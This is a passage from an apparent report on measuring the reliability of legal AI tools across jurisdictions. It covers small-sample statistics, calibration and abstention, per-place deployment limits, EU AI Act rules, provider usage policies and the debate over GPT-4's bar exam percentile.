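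These scores are low partly because the marking is strict. With partial credit, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85%. But many failures were serious. Across all 13 models, answers missed at least one of the most important criteria on 29.5% of questions.

The agents gave fully correct answers to 21.5% of the 48 questions that compared jurisdictions and 27.2% of all questions. The margin of error for the 48 questions is about 7 points, so this difference could be due to chance. The difference is clearer for the wider group of 116 questions that require reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting precedents. Agents got 20.4% of these right and 29.9% of the others, and every model did worse on this group than on the others. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were about as hard as the average question, which suggests that agents can often detect outdated law when the question calls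 for it.

Neither version of the results gives scores by state, so they can't show whether search helps as much with Wyoming law as with California law. Results by area of law are a poor substitute. Family law, which is mostly state law in the United States, had the lowest average in the public ranking, at 15.9%. But immigration law, which is mostly federal, was also below average at 26.3%, though that score is based on only 11 questions.

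### Could search remove the gap?

There is a strong case that search tools could close the gap. A small state's statutes can be as complete and easy to search as a large state's, even if far fewer people write about them. When given the right documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered almost all of Molfetta and colleagues' questions. STARA applied one method to all 50 states and found provisions that expert lawyers had missed. The best agents have also improved quickly, and many of their remaining errors may disappear as models get better at reading and checking sources.

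A legal search tool can close the gap only if its database contains the current law of the place, including regulations and local rules where they matter. The tool must also have the place and date of the facts, and restrict its search to the law that applied there and then. The model must apply the local text even when a more common rule contradicts it, but also detect when that text is out of date. Yang and colleagues found small gains from retrieval in CrossLex, which shows that adding a search step doesn't guarantee correct answers with correct sources. If the tool finds no law that governs the question, it should report that to the user instead of substituting another place's law.

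Small jurisdictions are less likely to meet the first condition, because vendors have more reason to build databases for large markets. Web search reduces this problem but hasn't removed it. In Liu, Zhong and colleagues' test of public-service questions, models with web search still answered local questions less well on average than federal ones.

To test whether a tool closes a gap, a tester can repeat the first two steps of the diagnosis in two jurisdictions and also measure a score using the tool's own search. The next table adds invented search scores to the earlier example of a large and a small state.

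| | From memory | With the tool's search | With the correct rule supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large state | 85% | 91% | 92% |
| Small state | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| Gap | 30 points | 16 points | 2 points |

Search roughly halves the gap here, to 16 points. The gap is only 2 points when both states' questions come with the correct rule, so the other 14 come from the search. The tester should examine the questions about the small state that the model got right with the rule supplied but wrong with search. If most of them depend on regulations that the database lacks, the vendor should add those regulations. If the tool retrieved a neighbouring state's statute instead, a jurisdiction filter is more likely to help.

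## Estimating reliability where few test questions exist

The invented small state in the last example had 100 questions with checked answers, but most real jurisdictions have none. A tester there can write a small test, use results from places that already have one, or look for signs of error that can be spotted without an answer key.

### What a small test can show

Suppose a model gets 40 of 50 questions right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing a standard error with every score. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it is

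SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 11 points, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%.

"True accuracy" means accuracy on all the questions of this kind that people might ask. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls this generalized accuracy and distinguishes it from accuracy on the fixed set of test questions. The difference shrinks if the test covers most of the possible questions. If a housing statute contains only 60 deadlines and fees and the test covers 50 of them, the margin for those 60 rules falls from 11 points to about 4.5.

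Miller's formula relies on an approximation that works for large tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests and found that the formula makes the margin too narrow. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. With a perfect score, p(1 − p) is zero, so the formula gives a margin of zero even when the test has only ten questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions. The Wilson interval is 67% to 89% for 40 right answers out of 50, and 72% to 100% for ten out of ten.

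A perfect score on n questions rules out error rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. A model with a true error rate of e has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of making no errors on n questions, and this chance drops to 5% when e is about 3/n. A perfect score on 50 questions therefore allows an error rate of up to about 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 questions without a mistake.

Small tests are better for detecting unreliable models than for confirming that a model is reliable. A model that is 80% accurate has only a 0.3% chance of getting ten or fewer of 20 questions right, so a score of ten is strong evidence that a model is less than 80% accurate. But a score of 20 out of 20 is still consistent with an error rate of 14%.

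### How many questions a comparison needs

Detecting a gap between two places takes many more questions than measuring accuracy roughly in one. A common standard is 80% power, meaning that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of questions needed in each place is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True accuracy in the two places | Questions needed in each |
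| --- | --- |
| 80% and 60% | about 80 |
| 80% and 70% | about 290 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 |

With only 50 questions in each place, a test can reliably detect only gaps of about 25 points.

Using the same facts in both places reduces the number of scenarios needed, because some scenarios are hard everywhere and that shared difficulty cancels out when the results are compared. Miller gives the formula for two models that answer the same questions, and it also works for one model tested in two places. If the results in the two places have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 150 scenarios instead of 290.

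### Questions that count for less

All of these figures assume that the questions are independent. Five questions about the same eviction are not, since a model that gets the statute wrong may miss all five. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per set of facts, and ρ is the correlation between results on questions that share facts. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent questions. For 50 questions built on ten sets of facts, with ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 3. The test is therefore only as precise as one with about 17 independent questions, and its margin of error is 19 points rather than 11.

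Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of sources affects the reliability of a test score. When 100 mathematics problems came from 100 different templates, the score varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The standard deviation rose to 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each, and 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. The effect was much weaker for programming tasks, where 40 tasks from two code repositories gave about as precise an estimate as 26 randomly chosen tasks.

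Legal questions can overlap even when their facts differ. In Curran and colleagues' test, every response that cited the New South Wales tenancy statute contained an error, so more questions about that statute would have added little information. Nobody seems to have published ρ for legal tests, but testers could estimate it from existing results. Qiu found that results from ten earlier systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical new system well, and that results from three systems did so nearly as well.

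Asking the same question repeatedly is an even weaker substitute for new questions. It reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from the choice of test questions. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, even endless repetition reduces the error no more than tripling the number of questions would. Repetition doesn't help at all if the model gives the same answer every time.

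### Borrowing strength from tested places

Partial pooling combines a small local test with results from elsewhere. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, recommend it for AI evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 data points. In its simplest form, the tester treats the results from other places as a number of imaginary questions that the model has already answered here:

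estimate = (imaginary questions × accuracy elsewhere + right answers here) / (imaginary questions + questions here)

Suppose a model is about 80% accurate in other tested jurisdictions, and the tester uses that figure as a prior with the weight of 20 questions. If the model then gets six of ten local questions right, its estimated local accuracy is (20 × 0.8 + 6) / 30, or 73%, which is between the 60% measured locally and the 80% from elsewhere. The plausible range narrows from 31%–83%, using the ten questions alone, to 56%–87%.

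The weight of the prior should depend on how much true accuracy varies between the tested places. Counting the prior as 20 questions assumes a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the standard deviation is 15 points instead, the prior should count as only about six questions, and the estimate falls to 68%.

The choice of which places' results to pool also matters. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools results between subdomains of the same domain but keeps the domains independent. A tester could likewise pool Wyoming's results with those of other US states but not with Taiwan's.

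Partial pooling works only if the new place could just as well have been one of the tested ones. That assumption is doubtful here, because researchers tend to build tests for places with plenty of published law, and scarce text is a plausible cause of errors. If a model's true accuracy in a place with little published law is 50%, it will get about five of ten questions right, and the same prior will raise the estimate to 70%. Even with 50 local questions, the estimate would be about 59%. Pooling also narrows the range around the estimate, which makes the wrong number look more precise.

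Pooling can mislead within a single city too. In Sydney, 61% of the responses that cited the federal employment statute were free of errors. Suppose a tester uses that figure as a prior worth 20 questions and then sees 10 wrong responses out of 10 about the state tenancy statute. The pooled estimate of the error-free rate for tenancy law would still be 41%.

A tester can check how much the prior matters by trying a pessimistic one. With accuracy elsewhere set to 60%, six right answers out of ten give an estimate of 60% instead of 73%. If a decision depends on which figure is right, the tester needs more questions for that place. Luettgau and colleagues' models can also include predictors, such as the amount of published law. But if every tested place has a lot of published law, the prediction for a place with little is a guess, because the data don't cover such places.

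Reweighting the results of a US test can't show how accurate a model is on foreign law, so without further assumptions researchers can only calculate bounds on its overall accuracy. If a model is 85% accurate for the 70% of users who live in places the test covers, its overall accuracy is 59.5% if it is always wrong for the other 30% and 89.5% if it is always right for them.

### Agreement between repeated answers

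Without an answer key, a tester can ask each question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. Curran and colleagues took ten samples per question and found a rank correlation of −0.89 between the number of identical answers and the error rate. A correlation of −1 would mean that the error rate always fell as agreement rose.

This correlation overstates how useful agreement is for judging a single answer. It is calculated from average error rates at ten levels of agreement, so it would be −1 even if the error rate fell only from 55% to 46% in one-point steps as agreement rose. The correlation was also weaker for GPT-4o (−0.60) than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (−0.88) or Gemini 1.5 Pro (−0.93). Curran and colleagues counted only word-for-word matches as agreement, so two correct answers with different wording counted as disagreement.

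A more serious problem is that models can be consistently wrong. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), a study of models' guesses about statistical relationships, describes each guess as the sum of three parts:

guess = true value + the model's own bias + random variation

Averaging many guesses removes the random variation but leaves the bias. Switching to another company's model didn't help much. On one dataset, guesses from two companies' models correlated at 0.985, about as strongly as repeated guesses from a single model.

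A model that always applies the majority rule in a minority-rule state would be perfectly consistent but always wrong. High agreement among a model's answers therefore doesn't show that they are correct, though low agreement is a good reason to check them.

Grouping answers by agreement doesn't save much marking either. Suppose 400 of 500 answers show high agreement and 100 show low agreement. A lawyer marks 40 from each group and finds 10% of the high-agreement answers and 60% of the low-agreement answers wrong. The estimated overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%, or 20%, with a margin of about 8 points. Marking 80 answers chosen at random would have given a margin of about 9 points.

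### Whether confidence matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Expected calibration error measures how far a model falls short of this. The tester groups answers by confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, weighted by group size. Suppose a model is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 70% are right, and 60% confident in 40 others, of which 50% are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.16.

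Dahl and colleagues calculated the calibration error for four models from 2023. They measured confidence by how many of ten sampled answers agreed with the model's most probable answer, so their results also test repeated sampling as a way to estimate confidence. All four models were overconfident. The error was 0.06 for PaLM 2, 0.10 for GPT-3.5, 0.19 for GPT-4 and 0.42 for Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most accurate model, but PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 were better calibrated.

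They also report that calibration was worse for lower courts, but their detailed results only partly support this. On the four tasks in those results that cover every court level, GPT-4's calibration error with worked examples averages 0.20 for the Supreme Court, 0.23 for the courts of appeals and 0.15 for the district courts. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 also have their highest error for the courts of appeals and their lowest for the district courts. When the task of naming the court is excluded, GPT-4's average error is highest for the Supreme Court, at 0.26, and lowest for the district courts.

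A model can have low calibration error without being useful. PaLM 2 gave the wrong citation for 99.9% of district court cases, but its calibration error on that task was 0.001, because its answers varied so much that its measured confidence was also close to zero. Testers should therefore always report calibration alongside accuracy.

### Declining to answer

A well-calibrated system could decline the questions it is likely to get wrong. *Commit or Abstain?* tested this in October 2026 with 5,314 questions about US case law. Models had to pick which of several holdings a court had cited a case for, or choose "none of these". The correct holding was missing from 1,670 of the questions, yet six text-generating models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those.

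The study also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding on 30% of the questions that had no correct option, but it also declined to answer 26% of the questions that did have one. Users can set a threshold for when such a model declines, but finding a good threshold requires questions with known answers. The study used about 1,600, far more than most small jurisdictions have.

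Requiring two models to agree needs no threshold. In the study, accepting Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only when a decision model chose the same option reduced wrong citations from 18.4% of all questions to 9.4%, but raised the share sent to a person unnecessarily from 3.0% to 12.7%. The method may work less well for obscure law, where models from different developers may lack the same facts.

Training can improve calibration a lot. Training on 10,000 questions with known answers reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 0.50 to 0.02. Training on Jev's probabilities instead of known answers worked almost as well (0.03). But all the training and test questions concerned US case law, so the result doesn't show that a model calibrated on it would stay calibrated on Scottish or Taiwanese law.

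### A minimum plan for a small jurisdiction

With these substitutes, evaluators still need some questions whose answers a local lawyer has checked. A small jurisdiction could adapt Curran and colleagues' design, in which two lawyers marked answers to 100 scenarios on four topics, as follows.

| Questions | Purpose | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 common problems, each with different facts | Accuracy in this place | About 8 points either way at 80% accuracy |
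| The same 100 problems set in a well-tested place | The gap between the two places | Detects a gap of about 12 points if results have a correlation of 0.5 |
| 20 points on which local law departs from a better-known rule | Wrong-jurisdiction answers | Exposes frequent errors only |

The 100 problems should come from people in the jurisdiction, for example through a legal-aid clinic or a court help desk, with private details removed. They should cover many statutes, regulations and local rules, because additional questions about the same statute provide less information. With 25 questions per topic, the margin of error for each topic is about 16 points, so the test can't rank topics unless the differences are large. The tester should report the 20 questions about unusual local rules separately, since including them in the main score would make the model look worse than it is on everyday problems.

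A lawyer who practises in the jurisdiction should write the answers, with sources and dates, before seeing any model output. A second local lawyer should mark the responses, and both lawyers should mark the same 25 to check whether they agree. The well-tested jurisdiction needs its own lawyer too. This costs far less than the most ambitious legal datasets. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimate of $2 million for one with 510 labelled contracts.

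An AI marker can extend the lawyers' work to more questions if the tester corrects for its errors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against calculating statistics directly from an AI marker's scores and offers corrections. In a simple correction, the AI marks 500 answers and a lawyer marks a random 50 of them. Suppose the AI accepts 85% of the 500, but on the shared 50 it accepts 86% and the lawyer only 76%. The tester subtracts that 10-point difference from 85% to get a corrected estimate of 75%.

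If even 100 questions are too many, the tester can start with 20 chosen at random. A model that gets ten or fewer right is almost certainly less than 80% accurate, and the tester can stop there. If it does better, the lawyers should mark the other 80 before anyone relies on the score.

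## Deciding where and for whom a legal AI tool may be used

A test shows how often a tool is wrong in a jurisdiction. Whether people there should use it depends on how many of the wrong answers reach someone who acts on them:

uncaught error rate = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

An error is caught if someone notices and corrects it before anyone relies on the answer. Suppose a legal-aid organisation works in two invented states, Eastland and Westland. When its tool helps people fill in court forms, 10% of its answers are wrong in Eastland and 35% in Westland. The organisation wants uncaught errors to make up no more than 5% of all answers. Checking must then catch

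required share = 1 − limit / error rate

The people checking the answers must catch at least 1 − 5/10, or 50%, of the errors in Eastland and 1 − 5/35, or about 86%, in Westland.

### Setting the limits

The organisation should first list every pairing of jurisdiction and task, because a tool may be good enough to explain legal terms in Westland but not to calculate deadlines there. Each task then needs its own limit, based on how much harm an error would do and how likely someone is to correct it.

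Suppose the organisation accepts that wrong answers may do lasting harm to at most 1 in 100 people who ask. If court clerks return faulty fee-waiver forms and people fix four out of five of them in time, an uncaught error rate of 5% does lasting harm to 1% of people, so the limit for these forms is 5%. If nobody can repair a missed deadline for answering an eviction claim, the limit for that task is 1%.

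Whether an error rate of 1 in 100 is acceptable is a value judgement that no test can settle. The limit should be lower when someone could lose a home than when they could lose a $50 fee. The direction of an error also matters. If a tenant has 14 days to respond, an answer of 7 days would make them rush, but an answer of 21 days could make them miss the deadline and lose their home. If testers record the direction of each error, they can count only the dangerous ones against the limit.

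The organisation can estimate the share of errors that checkers catch by mixing answers with known errors into their ordinary work. If the checkers find 36 of 40 planted errors, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 96%. A rate of 90% seems enough for Westland's forms, but at 77% about 8% of all answers would still contain errors the checkers had missed.

The error rates are also uncertain. If the 10% and 35% each come from 100 questions, the true rates could plausibly be as high as 17% and 45%. Checkers would then have to catch 71% of errors in Eastland and 89% in Westland.

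Two checks in a row may catch fewer errors than expected. If software that looks up citations catches 40% of errors and a lawyer catches 70% of the rest, together they catch 82%, slightly too few for Westland. The true figure could be lower, because an error that gets past the software, such as a real statute from the wrong state, may also be harder for the lawyer to spot.

### Choosing what the tool may do

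For each pairing, the organisation can let the tool answer fully, let it answer only when it shows the official text that supports the answer, have it refer the person to a human, or offer no service. The next table continues the invented example, assuming that lawyers catch 90% of errors and self-represented litigants catch 20%.

| Task | Limit | Error rate: Eastland / Westland | Uncaught, lawyers: Eastland / Westland | Uncaught, self-represented: Eastland / Westland |
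| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explaining a legal term | 10% | 4% / 8% | 0.4% / 0.8% | 3.2% / 6.4% |
| Filling in a fee-waiver form | 5% | 10% / 35% | 1% / 3.5% | 8% / 28% |
| Finding an eviction deadline | 1% | 8% / 30% | 0.8% / 3% | 6.4% / 24% |

The tool can explain legal terms to everyone in both states. Lawyers can also use it for forms in both states and for deadlines in Eastland only.

When self-represented litigants in Eastland use the tool for forms, it is slightly over the limit. Showing the court's own instructions next to each answer might help, but only if users then catch half of the errors instead of a fifth, which the organisation should test. In Westland, staff should check each form before the litigant files it. For deadlines, the tool should refer self-represented litigants in both states to a person who can read the notice. "No service" is the right setting for untested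 tasks when nobody is available to check the answers, but the tool should still tell people that it can't help.

Checking a tool's output also has to be worth the time. In *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, Davies (2026), a criminal defence lawyer in Kansas, describes clients who send 20 pages of AI research when they have one question. If a chatbot gives a Tennessee ruling to someone charged in Kansas, the lawyer has to read the ruling, check whether Kansas law is the same and compare the facts with the client's, when it might be quicker to answer the client's question directly.

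Showing sources doesn't make an answer safe when the law is unsettled. Charlotin (2026), in *AI & Law Stuff*, gives an example from France, where nobody is sure which of two bodies could review a budget adopted by government ordinance. Much of the debate is in paywalled journals, but one eminent jurist argued in a free blog post that the Council of State has jurisdiction. Harvey, an AI tool for lawyers, gave that answer, relying mainly on the post, and acknowledged contrary views only later. Some models noted that the question was open, especially when Charlotin asked in French. Most answers also cited a rival post that reaches the opposite conclusion, but rarely used it for more than background. A self-represented litigant who followed the links would find real sources and could still miss the disagreement.

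### Establishing the place and retesting

These limits work only if the tool can identify which pairing a question belongs to. Models often assume a place when none is specified, so the tool should establish it before answering. The user's home address may not be enough. For a dispute over a deposit, the tool should ask where the rented home is, and for a court notice, which court issued it. If the organisation hasn't tested the tool for that place, the tool should refer the user to a person instead of applying the limits for a neighbouring state.

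The organisation should also record which law each test question depends on. When a legislature amends that law, the organisation can stop using the tool for the affected tasks until a lawyer has updated the answers and someone has rerun the questions. It should repeat the whole test when the model changes, because a newer model isn't always better. In Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's test of ChatGPT, for example, GPT-5.1 had a higher rate of false citations than the best GPT-4o version. If the provider can replace the model without notice, the organisation can rerun a small set of questions every week.

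The retest should include questions in users' own words. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites research in which incomplete prompts were twice as likely as complete ones to produce worse results after a change of model or prompt.

### People without lawyers

In Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report*, which Davies cites, nearly one in four American adults surveyed had used AI to answer a legal question, and 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer. Clio sells software to law firms, and the 46% figure measures only what people expect to do. Even so, many people already get legal answers from AI without a lawyer to check them.

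Many people also go to court without a lawyer. According to Lou and Shin, 27% of federal civil cases in the United States between 2000 and 2019 had at least one self-represented party. In state courts, the share is about three-quarters of some 20 million civil cases a year.

Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks can't show how well AI serves people without a lawyer, because the test questions come from experts who have already selected and ordered the relevant facts. Such scores are an upper bound on how well a model does for these people. This criticism partly applies to Curran and colleagues' test of three cities, because the researchers condensed ordinary people's posts before giving them to the models.

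Lou and Shin took 100 English multiple-choice questions from LEXam, Fan and colleagues' collection of Swiss law exams, and made them harder to read. In some versions, they inserted a typo every two, three or four words. In others, they put blocks of 10 or 30 sentences about scenery before and after the question, or scattered such sentences through it. Accuracy generally fell for all three models tested (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini), and the models' ranking changed.

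This is weak evidence about current tools because the models are small and old, and a sample of 100 questions can't measure small drops. The altered questions are also unrealistic, since few people misspell every fourth word or describe a landscape when asking about their rent. Lou and Shin present the experiment as a starting point and argue that irrelevant details closer to the topic would cause larger drops than descriptions of scenery.

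The experiment also doesn't test questions with missing facts, which may matter more than typos. Davies gives the example of a business owner who asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a contract. If she agreed by email to wait another week, the advice could change, but she may not think to mention it, so a model can mislead her even if it summarises the law perfectly.

A better test would have people without legal training describe a problem in their own words and a lawyer describe the same problem. An earlier experiment that Lou and Shin cite did this with court claims. Retired judges, who didn't know who had written each claim, rated lay people's claims lower overall, though there were exceptions in both directions. The test should also let the tool ask follow-up questions, because a good question might bring out the missing email.

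The results could change the decisions in the table, which uses the same error rates for lawyers and self-represented litigants. If the error rate for forms in Eastland is 10% when a lawyer writes the description but 20% when a lay person does, and users catch a fifth of errors, then 16% of the answers lay people receive are uncaught errors, compared with 8% for lawyers.

### What courts report

Australia's Federal Court received 861 new cases from people without lawyers in 2025–26, 80% more than the year before (So, 2026, *Federal Court fields major uptick in self-litigated cases*). Chief Justice Debra Mortimer reported that such cases can take two or three times as many listings, orders and communications as cases in which everyone has a lawyer. An organisation setting limits on a legal AI tool should therefore consider the burden on courts and opponents as well as on users.

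AI may have contributed to the increase, and a court spokesman noted that parties were using it more. But *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the court's figures don't link the rise to AI. Over half of the cases concerned migration, so a change in migration decisions could also be responsible. Neilson (2026) reports in *Federal Court wants to know what drives unrepresented litigants* that a researcher is examining a decade of the court's data to find out why people go without lawyers.

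*FCFCOA denies unlawful termination claim* (Carolino, 2026) describes a man who put "blind faith" in an AI "legal expert" and lost his unlawful termination claim. The judge found that his reliance on a misleading list of evidence came close to contempt of court. He might have lost without the AI, so the case doesn't show that it changed the outcome.

Counts of incidents involving AI-fabricated material in court can't be used to rank countries by how accurate AI is on their law. Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such material, and a country's total there depends on how many people file cases, how many of them use AI, how closely judges and opponents check citations, and whether courts publish their decisions. Suppose one country has 100 known incidents among a million AI-assisted filings and another has 20 among 10,000. The first has five times as many incidents but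 one-twentieth the rate. Nobody can calculate the real rates because the number of AI-assisted filings is unknown.

### The EU AI Act

Under Article 10(4) of the EU's AI Act, the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk AI system must take account of the specific geographical setting where people will use it, as far as the system's purpose requires. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text, including amendments from July 2026. A company that sells a system to French and German courts would presumably need data that takes account of both countries' law. But Article 10 doesn't set a minimum accuracy for each place.

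The rule also covers few legal tools. Point 8(a) of Annex III, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, classes a system as high-risk if a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses it to help research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. A research tool for law firms or a chatbot for tenants doesn't fit this description.

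The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classes a system as high-risk if it analyses the facts of a case and suggests to a judge which laws and precedents apply. Its examples of systems that are not high-risk include a tool that only searches a database by keyword or area of law, and a chatbot on a court's website that informs the public about procedural steps, documents, deadlines and remedies. Article 10(4) therefore doesn't apply to such a chatbot, although someone could lose their case if it gave them the wrong deadline.

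The requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared. FEDIL's *AI Act update* lists a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain high-risk systems used by public authorities, so some courts may have longer to comply.

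### Lawyers' duties and court guidance

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who signs a filing, whether a lawyer or a self-represented litigant, to make a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. What is reasonable depends on the circumstances.

The High Court of England and Wales held in *Ayinde* in June 2025 that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. In a case heard at the same time, a solicitor had relied on false citations that the client had found using AI. Lawyers therefore need to check research from their clients as carefully as research from their own tools.

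A duty to check AI output doesn't guarantee that lawyers will catch its errors. Neilson (2026), in *Blame the chatbot*, describes misuse of generative AI as a regular occurrence in Australian courtrooms and disciplinary investigations, and Lou and Shin mention false citations in a filing by a top American law firm in April 2026. An organisation should measure how many errors its lawyers catch instead of assuming that they catch them all.

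In March 2026, Australia's Federal Court published a practice note for people without lawyers, in English and eight other languages. The note explains what the court requires of them, according to So. But practice differs within the country. Neilson (2026) reports in *‘Lack of uniformity’* that a Federal Court judge has described a "lack of uniformity" in how well members of Australian courts and tribunals understand AI and its risks. The list of places where a tool may be used should therefore record each court's rules on AI alongside the test results, because accurate help with a document is of little use if the court restricts the use of AI to prepare it.

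### What AI providers allow

An organisation that builds its tool on a commercial model must also follow the provider's terms. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have banned building or offering AI tools that give others tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also ban automating high-stakes legal actions, including submissions, without human review.

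Earlier ChatGPT terms prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license". Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes this wording and presents such terms as a way to shift liability to users. The new wording covers tools for other people, so it doesn't appear to stop a tenant from asking ChatGPT about their own eviction.

Which legal work requires a licence depends on the jurisdiction. In England, anyone can give general legal advice, but only authorised people can carry out certain activities, such as conducting litigation. US states restrict legal advice much more widely. Under OpenAI's terms, the same chatbot could therefore need a lawyer's involvement in Ohio but not in London.

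Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review AI-generated advice about an individual's legal rights or a specific legal matter before anyone delivers it to that individual. The same applies to legal documents for the individual to sign or file. The reviewer must have the authority to change the advice or document, and the individual must be told clearly that AI was used. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, but needs a licence only where the law requires one, so in some places an experienced adviser who isn't a lawyer could do the review.

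None of these terms sets an error rate or lists jurisdictions where a model is reliable. In the invented example, Anthropic's policy would require human review of a fee-waiver form in Eastland even if the tool made no errors there. In Westland, the same policy would allow a reviewer who misses half of the errors, even though 17.5% of the forms would still contain errors after review.

### Do limits by place deny people help?

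The main objection to these limits is that they take help away from people who have no lawyer. The effect could be greatest in small or poor jurisdictions, where models may be less accurate but free legal advice is often scarce, so people who are denied a tool may not get better advice elsewhere.

Suppose Westland's tool stops answering questions about forms, and 100 people look for help elsewhere. Sixty ask a general chatbot that is wrong 45% of the time, 15 reach a legal-aid lawyer who gives the right answer, and 25 give up. In total, 27 people get a wrong answer and 48 get a right one. If the tool had answered everyone, 35 would have gotten a wrong answer and 65 a right one. Whether the restriction helps depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

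Supporters of limits reply that poor answers may harm these people most. Lou and Shin argue that the people whose questions are most likely to produce errors are also the least able to detect them. They also warn that better models could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, because lawyers can supply the clear questions on which models improve most. This is plausible, but a wider gap wouldn't necessarily leave self-represented litigants worse off, since their results could also improve, though more slowly than lawyers' results.

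A wrong answer can also stop someone from looking further. A tenant who is wrongly told that a deadline is 21 days might not call the court, as they might have done if they had received no answer. *When legal information becomes false confidence* (Ippolito, 2026) describes AI as both a significant opportunity for access to justice and a source of false confidence.

The case for allowing an error-prone tool is strongest when doing nothing also leads to a loss. If a tenant would otherwise ignore an eviction claim and lose automatically, a tool that gives the right deadline 70% of the time could save many homes. The case is weaker when a wrong answer leaves people worse off than doing nothing, for example if a tool wrongly tells tenants that they can stop paying rent. An organisation should therefore compare the tool with what its users would otherwise do, not only with a lawyer. This comparison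 could justify tolerating more errors about deadlines in a place with no legal aid, but not where a tenant can reach a free adviser the same day.

A randomised trial could settle this dispute. Accuracy tests can't, because they don't show what people do with the answers. Researchers would offer the tool to half of the people who contact a court help desk and the usual referral to the other half. They would then use court records to compare how many in each group responded on time, lost by default or kept their homes. They should compare everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it. The second group should include people who use a general chatbot, because some people will do that wherever the tool isn't available.

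Such a trial would need about 1,470 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in default judgments from 40% to 35%. A small jurisdiction may not have enough cases, but several with similar error rates could run the trial together. Researchers should also ask participants whether they sought other help, to test whether wrong answers stop people from looking further.

If people in places like Westland did better with the tool despite its 35% error rate, the 5% limit would be too strict there. If they did worse while people in places like Eastland did better, that would be good evidence for setting different limits for different places.

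## Stating what legal test scores show about general competence

The scores that AI companies publish are of little help to an organisation that sets limits for each jurisdiction, because the companies report most of them as ability in "law" without naming a jurisdiction. People have treated passing a legal test as evidence of general legal competence since at least 2023, when GPT-4 passed the US bar exam.

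### GPT-4's bar exam result

US law graduates generally have to pass a bar exam before they can practise, and most states use the Uniform Bar Exam. Researchers led by the law professor Daniel Martin Katz gave it to GPT-4, which scored 297 out of 400. State pass marks ranged from 260 to 272, according to Fast Company Middle East. OpenAI placed the model "around the top 10% of test-takers", Tech Brew (2024) reports. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* puts GPT-4 at the 90th percentile and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, at the 10th.

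A percentile depends on the comparison group. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, objected that GPT-4's 90th-percentile ranking came from a comparison with people who took the bar exam in Illinois in February, many of whom had already failed it in July. GPT-4 was at about the 69th percentile when compared with a July group. Among first-time takers only, it was at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays, according to The Tech Tribune's *MIT*. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reports Martínez as saying that people who passed would be the best group for a comparison with actual lawyers. GPT-4 ranks lower still among them. The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

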